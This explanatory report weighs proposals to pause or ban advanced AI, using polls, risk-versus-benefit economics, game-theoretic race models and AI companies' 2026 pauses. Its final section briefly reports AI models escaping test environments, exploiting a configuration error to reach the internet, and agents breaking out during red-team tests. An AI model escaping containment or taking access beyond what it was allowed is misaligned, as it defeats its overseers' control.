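American polls had results similar to Politico's, with support for restraint in both parties. An Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters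 Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent overall and 63 percent of Republicans supported the combined pause and permanent ban on superintelligence. Because the question joined the two measures, the poll does not show how many people wanted only one of them.

### How the question changes the answer

The polls in the table differ in wording, date and sample, so wording may explain only part of the gaps between their results.

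| Poll, September 2026 | Choice offered | For restraint | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, likely U.S. voters | Support or oppose a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% | 25% |
| AP-NORC, U.S. adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% | 35% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, U.S. adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Public First for Politico, U.S. adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 48% | 31–40% (range for all six countries) |
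| Reuters/Ipsos, U.S. adults | Developing AI safely matters more, or staying ahead of the world does | 73% | 23% |

Support was lowest when the question mentioned lost benefits. The gap between 68 and 48 percent is much larger than sampling error alone would produce. But people also tend to agree with a proposal when a pollster asks only whether they support it, and the Politico question included another cue, the statement that AI is already good enough.

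About half of Americans choose a pause on AI when the only alternative is to continue, but few choose a complete stop when they can ask for slower development instead. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, days after Politico's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most preferred to slow it. Respondents gave competition with China and the hope of medical and scientific discoveries as reasons. A UN ban on creating AI is much closer to a complete stop.

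Mentioning China has a smaller effect on public opinion than politicians' speeches might suggest. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73 percent put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front of other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, paid YouGov to test five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected each one, and that 63 percent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Trump's voters are more divided. In Politico's poll, 44 percent of them supported a pause and 40 percent opposed it, while almost half said America should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

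Answers to questions about extinction depend most on where the pollster draws the line between a small risk and a serious one. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53 percent of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A year later, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent). 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports a Politico poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought destruction almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate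 one. Depending on the cutoff, the share of worried Americans in that poll is 17, 37 or 63 percent. The 37 percent who saw at least a significant risk is close to the 33 percent in the Ipsos poll, so opinion may be steadier than the headlines suggest.

People answer these questions without having to give anything up. In the Yahoo News poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In the Ipsos poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, although 57 percent called it bad for society. Support for a pause might shrink if the pause delayed a treatment for someone's illness or reduced a pension fund, and it might grow after another serious incident. The polls show governments that voters would tolerate or welcome restraint at first, but not how long they would accept its drawbacks.

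### Whether a small probability justifies a ban

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies their treaty, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of AI destroying a civilisation and no accepted theory for working out the odds.

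Grace takes a position between these two. In the AI Impacts article, she writes that governments bet on guesses about the future whether or not they regulate a technology, so the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than unspoken ones. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and would often rather respond with urgent, dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers. Her argument supports taking the danger seriously but does not by itself support a ban.

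Even a reliable 10 percent would be the wrong number for the decision. What matters is how much a ban would change it. If p is the chance of catastrophe without a ban and q the chance with one, the ban is worth having when

(p − q) × the harm of a catastrophe > the cost of the ban.

If a ban cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9, it would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, about as many as died in the Second World War. On these numbers, a supporter needs the ban to work only slightly. But AI Impacts acknowledges a worry that people who are not used to probabilities say 5 percent when they mean something like 0.01 percent. If the true risk were 0.01 percent and the ban removed a tenth of it, it would save an expected 82,000 lives, and delaying one important medicine could cause more deaths than that. Surveys cannot show which of these cases is closer to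 the truth.

The surveys also do not measure how a ban would change the risk. Opponents of a ban can accept the researchers' 10 percent estimate and still argue that a ban would raise the risk if it pushed development into secret laboratories or let chips accumulate until the agreement collapsed. The general question that AI Impacts asked also has no deadline, and researchers who expect the danger after 2050 have less reason to stop work now than Hubinger, who fears it within ten years.

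Supporters can still argue that a government can lift an unnecessary ban, whereas extinction is permanent. But a ban can also do permanent harm if it delays a treatment and people die in the meantime.

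## What a ban would cost human development

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Opponents of a ban argue that AI could prevent many of these deaths by helping scientists find drugs and by bringing sound medical advice to places with few doctors. They say it could also tutor children in schools that lack teachers, and raise incomes by doing useful work more cheaply. If they are right, people would die because of a ban, just as they do in a disaster, though nobody could name the victims. Poor countries would lose most, because many of their patients, in rural Africa for example, never see a doctor and would have nothing to replace the AI's advice.

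Opponents add that a freeze would favour the countries already ahead, because the United States and China would keep their strong models while other countries would lose the chance to build their own.

Researchers have measured some of AI's benefits in clinics and classrooms. The largest claims, such as that AI will cure most diseases, are forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

### Trials in clinics and classrooms

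Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there treat patients without a doctor, much as nurse practitioners do. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to check the notes for possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without it, she said, the child "would have just gone home".

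To measure how often AI Consult helps, OpenAI and Penda compared 39,849 visits with and without it in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, and fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

Researchers from the University of Birmingham and their partners then ran a randomised trial that measured patients' health directly, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to receive the tool and 51 to work without it. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0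 percent of the rest. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They concluded that the tool was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

The University of Birmingham emphasises that the tool improved the quality of officers' notes and recommendations. This is consistent with the main result, because treatment failed for only one patient in fifty, which made a small improvement hard to detect, and two weeks is too short to measure what a child gains from an early heart diagnosis. The trial is still evidence against the claim that today's chatbots are already saving many lives in poor countries.

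The evidence from schools is more encouraging. In Nigeria, the World Bank ran a randomised trial of a six-week after-school English programme in which secondary-school pupils practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who weren't in the programme, a large effect for such a short course. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the extra teaching time.

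Both trials used existing models. They therefore show what a country would lose if a ban switched off or gradually degraded its current tools, but little about what more capable AI would add.

### How much growth to expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ so widely that a decade's delay could cost almost nothing or more than half of people's potential income. In one of the best-known low estimates, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that within ten years AI would affect tasks that make up about 4.6 percent of the American economy and cut their cost by 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. He also warned that cheaper production does not necessarily make people better off, since some profitable uses of AI are harmful.

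Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early tools, and AI has improved a great deal since. His method also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up invention. Models that include it can produce explosive growth, because better machines produce ideas that lead to still better machines. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys this work and notes that the outcome depends on how easily machines can replace people and on bottlenecks, meaning steps that AI can't speed up. For example, if a new drug needs three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials in patients, AI that made the laboratory work instantaneous would still leave a seven-year wait.

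An economy that grew at 10 percent a year would be about 2.6 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent, the average US rate over the past 150 years. A ban that prevented the faster growth would by then cost people more than half the income they could have had. But in the scenarios that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled, wages may rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition. A country could become much richer while many of its workers became poorer, which would hardly count as human development.

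### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford who studies long-run growth, asked how much extinction risk such gains could justify. He told SIEPR, the university's institute for economic policy, that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet, but potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI makes incomes grow 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

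yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times their average consumption of $40,000. At a risk of 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent, which is less than 10, so society should use the AI. At a risk of 2 percent, it is 12 percent, and society should stop at once. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures.

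As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them than more income, so at some point the gamble is no longer worth taking. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. At a risk of 1 percent a year, Jones finds that a society with γ of 1 should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer at a 4 percent chance of extinction.

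In a second version, society either adopts AI and faces a single extinction risk when it does, or goes without AI forever. This is close to a choice between permitting advanced AI and banning it permanently. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Growth rises and death rates also halve | Income becomes infinite at once |
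|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Most economists who work with such models use values of γ above 1, and Jones himself finds the results in the top row unappealing. In the other two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people can enjoy only so much. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. If AI halved death rates and so doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a risk of more than one in four would be acceptable.

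The 10 percent median estimate from AI researchers lies between these results. With γ of 2, a 10 percent risk of extinction is unacceptable for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves death rates. On Jones's assumptions, the case against a permanent ban therefore depends much more on medicine than on income. The forecasts for medicine are also the furthest from anything the Kenyan trial measured.

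Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI brings medical gains. In the infinite-income case with γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 percent to 3 if AI brings no medical gains, because extinction destroys a future that counts for more. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91, because later generations would live longer too. Jones also notes that his formula treats a certain loss of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is much worse, and accounting for that view would lower every figure in the table.

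Jones's models also leave out safety research, which could make a delay worthwhile even for a society that will eventually use AI. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends them to include a pause. In the version Houlden released after correcting a coding error in August 2025, pausing first is best in some cases. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers paying for safety directly. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head in the United States. In most of the cases Jones examined, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national income every year, about $300 billion in the United States, to reduce AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. So the models in which some extinction risk is acceptable also imply that governments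 should spend far more to reduce it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, argues against waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does, though not all at once.

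He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is so low that it would correspond to a life of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the medical forecast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates the case in which AI adds only 20 years to the average life, and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

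The choice between building now and never building is unrealistic, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5 percent, about eight months at 20 percent, and more than nine years at 50 percent. If people also care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3 percent a year, the delays for the two higher risks lengthen to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that can do nearly everything people can, because they could then test the real thing. He therefore recommends an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

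One simplification makes Bostrom's delays too short. He represents 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But most deaths come in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. He therefore counts about three times too many deaths in the early years of a delay, and those deaths are the main harm of delay in his model. With 0.76 percent in his formula, the best delay at 20 percent risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

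Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people now alive, and he says that he left future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this restriction reckless in a paper that policymakers might use. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want, because he thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble for humanity without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Readers of the online version pointed out that the formula counts only average years of life, so it would also justify a treatment that was certain to kill almost 97 percent of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each.

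These replies weaken Bostrom's thresholds more than his main point, which is that waiting isn't safe either. The demand for consent also applies to a ban, since the sick and the old haven't agreed to wait. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't justify any particular policy, but he lists ways a pause could do harm. He thinks an international prohibition would be especially likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere if the ban were tightly enforced.

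### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation shows how the answer depends on two guesses. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a halt lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point, which saves an expected 82 million of the people now alive. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent 10 percent of the 62 million deaths each year. Each year of delay then costs 6.2 million lives, and the halt breaks even at

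82 million ÷ 6.2 million ≈ 13 years.

A halt saves lives on balance only if it is shorter than the break-even point. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that point falls to less than three years. The table shows how it changes with different values for both guesses.

| Cut in extinction risk | AI prevents 1% of deaths | AI prevents 10% | AI prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 13 years | 1.3 years | 3 months |
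| 1 percentage point | 132 years | 13 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 percentage points | 661 years | 66 years | 13 years |

Readers who doubt the medical forecasts will prefer the left-hand column, where a halt of several decades is easy to justify if it cuts the risk by one percentage point. Those who doubt that a ban would make AI safer will prefer the top row, and if a ban made AI more dangerous, no halt would be worthwhile, however short.

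A ten-year halt would postpone AI's benefits by ten years, even if AI would need years to affect death rates. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. The deaths resulting from the delay would therefore come later than the halt, but they still count in full toward the total.

Counting years of life instead of lives strengthens the case for a halt. By Bostrom's figure, a person who dies in an extinction loses 40 years on average, while a medicine that saves an elderly patient may add far fewer. If each death that AI prevents adds 20 years, the 13 years become 26. Curing old age would have the opposite effect, since each death prevented might then add centuries of life.

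Counting future generations changes the result more. About 130 million children are born each year, so at that rate extinction would also prevent around 13 billion births over the next century. Including them raises the expected benefit of a 1-point cut in extinction risk from 82 million lives to more than 210 million, and the break-even point from 13 years to about 34. People who care about all future generations would count many more. Those generations would lose little from a temporary halt, because they would still receive the benefits of AI once it ended, but a permanent ban would deny those benefits to every generation after ours. Concern for the distant future is therefore a reason to wait until AI is safe, but it can equally be a reason not to give AI up permanently.

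McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time but leaves humanity exposed for longer to threats such as engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. On his account, delay lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with these other threats. He recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones, but a ban on all AI would stop both.

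### What a narrower ban would keep

Supporters of a ban answer that they don't want to stop most of this. A ban on superintelligence, or even on new frontier models, would still allow many of the tools that help people today. Their reply is right about the benefits researchers have measured, but much weaker about the benefits that are only forecast.

| Benefit | AI it needs | Ban on all AI creation | Ban on new frontier models | Ban on superintelligence only |
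|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a clinical officer's notes | A general model that exists | Runs, but nobody may update it | Kept | Kept |
| Reading scans, modelling proteins | Specialised models | No new ones | Kept | Kept |
| More reliable tutors and medical advisers | Better general models | Lost | Delayed | Mostly kept |
| Growth of 10% a year, cures for ageing | Far more capable AI | Lost | Lost while the ban lasts | Probably lost while the ban lasts |

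The clinics in Nairobi could improve without a new frontier model. OpenAI reports that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of medical answers. It also describes a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. Health services could spend years closing that gap with the models they already have. This strengthens the case for a narrow ban, especially since the evidence comes from a company that sells frontier models.

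Newer models also tend to lower the price of a given level of ability, which matters most to a clinic with a small budget. A freeze that restricted research into efficiency, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would, might keep prices higher, though even that draft has exemptions for medicine.

The more dramatic benefits are a harder problem for supporters of a narrow ban. Jones observes that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are also those in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. A machine that could work out how ageing damages the body and design treatments might well need the general abilities that a superintelligence ban would forbid. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could still make some of these discoveries, but nobody knows how many. A narrow ban would keep nearly all the benefits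 anyone has measured, but it would postpone most of the gains that make the 10 percent column and Bostrom's 1,400 years look plausible.

Slowing development would give up less than stopping it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research for some months before resuming development. Computing power grows during those months, so the laboratory can then follow its original schedule with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from the laboratory over five years. All of the loss comes early, and customers receive nothing for the first two years, which would be serious for a clinic that depended on the service.

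Gan's main inputs, including the 75 percent, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The result also depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows. If a month provides less than 57 percent of the protection he assumes, the laboratory cannot meet his limit on danger without falling more than a year behind schedule. If it provides as much as he assumes, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4 percent of the five-year value. The gap between these figures and the cost of a permanent ban is a good reason to try slowing development first, if governments can make the laboratories do it.

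### Countries without strong models

A literal ban on creating AI would make it illegal for a Kenyan company to adapt an American model to Swahili or train one on local patients' records. The draft treaty would allow both, since it permits up to 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But no Kenyan company could build a rival to the strongest American models. Penda's tool would still rely on foreign suppliers, which could raise their prices with less risk that a newcomer would undercut them.

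The complaint that a freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage is fair, but it assumes the gap would otherwise close. The largest training runs are becoming more expensive and most of the chips are in a few countries, so the leaders might pull further ahead. A freeze would keep the ranking as it is, but it would give poorer countries time to adopt existing AI. Governments could also make access for those countries a condition of the freeze, in line with the General Assembly's resolutions on sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. The complaint would be much stronger without such a condition.

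Poorer people may also have better reasons than rich people to accept some risk, Jones argues, because extra money matters more to them. With γ of 2, his formula implies that an American with average consumption would accept an extinction risk of about 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. For someone who consumes a third as much, the figure is about 7.5 percent. The formula stops making sense for the very poorest, because it puts the value of a year of their lives below a year's consumption, but the acceptable risk clearly rises as consumption falls. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

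This argument assumes that the growth would reach poorer people. In Jones's model, everyone gets the same 10 percent growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies in rich countries, poorer people would face the same risk of extinction for much less benefit, and they would have good reason to prefer a halt.

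## Models of an AI race and the record of company pauses

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

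A developer that stops alone loses money and influence, and the danger remains while its rivals continue. Even companies that would like everyone to stop may therefore keep going. A national law could stop all the companies in one country, but its government would then have the same worry about other countries. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt must cover all countries.

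### A game between two countries

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. For illustration, leading alone is worth 10 to a country, racing together is worth 5 to each, falling behind is worth −5, and both stopping is worth 0. Racing may also cause a disaster in which each country loses L, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both race and 5 percent if only one does.

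If the rival stops, a country gets 0 by stopping too and 10 − 0.05L by racing alone. If the rival races, the country gets −5 − 0.05L by stopping and 5 − 0.1L by racing. In both cases, racing yields 10 − 0.05L more than stopping, so the country does better by racing as long as L is below 200.

When both countries race, each gets 5 − 0.1L, which is negative once L is above 50. When L is between 50 and 200, each country races even though both would be better off if both stopped, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is above 200, each country stops on its own, even if its rival races.

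When L is 100, each country gets −5 from a joint race and 0 from a joint halt, but a country that cheats on the halt gets 5. An expected penalty above 5 removes the incentive to cheat. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, for example, the penalty must exceed 10.

The penalty could simply be that the other country starts racing again, which would cut the cheat's payoff from 5 to −5. The threat is believable because the other country would get −5 by racing and −10 by staying stopped. If d is the chance of catching a cheat in time, the halt holds when

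(1 − d) × (10 − 0.05L) + d × (5 − 0.1L) < 0.

| Cost of disaster (L) | Each country's payoff if both race | Payoff for racing alone | Chance of detection needed for a halt to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 8 | Neither wants a halt |
| 60 | −1 | 7 | More than 88% |
| 100 | −5 | 5 | More than 50% |
| 150 | −10 | 2.5 | More than 20% |
| 250 | −20 | −2.5 | None; each stops unprompted |

Agreement can therefore come from greater belief in the danger or from reliable checks, and a government that fears disaster more can accept weaker checks. Doubling the chance of disaster has the same effect as doubling L. If the chances were a hundred times smaller, L would have to exceed 20,000 before either country would stop on its own. So governments that agree on how bad extinction would be can still disagree about whether to race.

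### When one racer is dangerous enough

The upper threshold of 200 exists only under the assumption that a country that stops alone halves the danger. But one reckless developer might be enough to cause the disaster. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent whether one country races or both do, a country whose rival races faces the same danger either way, so it prefers to race however large L is. If the rival stops, stopping is better once L is above 100. Above 100, both racing and both stopping are stable, and each country does what it expects the other to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a harsher model, in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is.

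Hassabis's answer fits this second version better, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would want to continue even if everyone else had stopped. But he gave up nothing by answering this way, so his answer is weak evidence of what he would do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions for both versions. In its model, a state that races is more likely to win but faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is stable if the harm from losing control would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that harm would be more than about 8.9 times the value of a safe victory.

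Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In the model, when two states pause, one of them still eventually reaches superintelligence safely, so the result supports a temporary halt more than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump promised the General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence.

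### What the example leaves out

The two-country example omits several things that would affect a real ban:

- **Other countries.** A third country that can race could end a halt between two, and every new party is another possible cheat.
- **Different beliefs.** If one government puts L at 250 and the other at 100, the first stops and the second races alone.
- **Domestic politics.** Companies, ministers and voters want different things, and elections reward short-term gains.
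- **Middle courses.** A country could slow down or spend more on safety without stopping.
- **Time.** Real governments can watch each other and respond, and researchers can make AI safer during a halt.
- **Imperfect checks.** Inspections cost money, and a false alarm could restart the race.

Two richer models address some of these gaps. The first lets developers choose how careful to be, and the second follows a halt over time.

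### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

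If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster among n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where e is the enmity between teams. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams the risk is 60 percent, and halving the enmity between them cuts it to 20 percent. In this model, mergers and better relations reduce the danger even without a ban.

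The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

This result may not count against inspections, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react to what they learn. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can see whether the other has stopped. If they see it at once, they stop by a definite point, but if detection is too slow, they may race until disaster is certain. When the firms only partly trust each other, however, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

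Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A ban would therefore need to cover models that companies use only internally, like those OpenAI was testing in July.

### How long a halt could hold

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that pause together while their stocks of chips keep growing. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer in time. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, by the same reasoning as in the two-country example.

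The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect cheating. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips to use. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the checks would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. At the original cost, no agreement is possible with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, because it could catch up in 4.4 months.

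Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the change is more reliable, since a halt that lets chips accumulate gives a cheater more computing power each month. A firm cap on chip production would slow this change, which is another reason to make the optional cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty compulsory. Matched safety research would also help by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's example, it extends the limit from 19 months to about 25.

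### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Both versions of the two-country example predict this when L is 100, because a company that is alone in keeping such a promise falls behind while much or all of the danger remains.

A few months later, however, companies began to pause without a treaty. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic also partially paused that month. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

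OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some agents reached the live internet during these tests. Training resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, which had not verified OpenAI's fixes, later reported further weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra.

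On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from building capabilities to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was poor.

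Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or see when pretraining starts. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing finished models, including two on 9 November.

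### Whether rivals slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their pauses to their own security needs, and neither made its pause conditional on a rival's. There is little sign that one company's pause led another to pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's eleven-day halt, though it may have been slowing work that outsiders could not see, such as training.

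Public support for slowing down spread much faster. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after the endorsements there were no new laws and no real enforcement, and models were still becoming more powerful.

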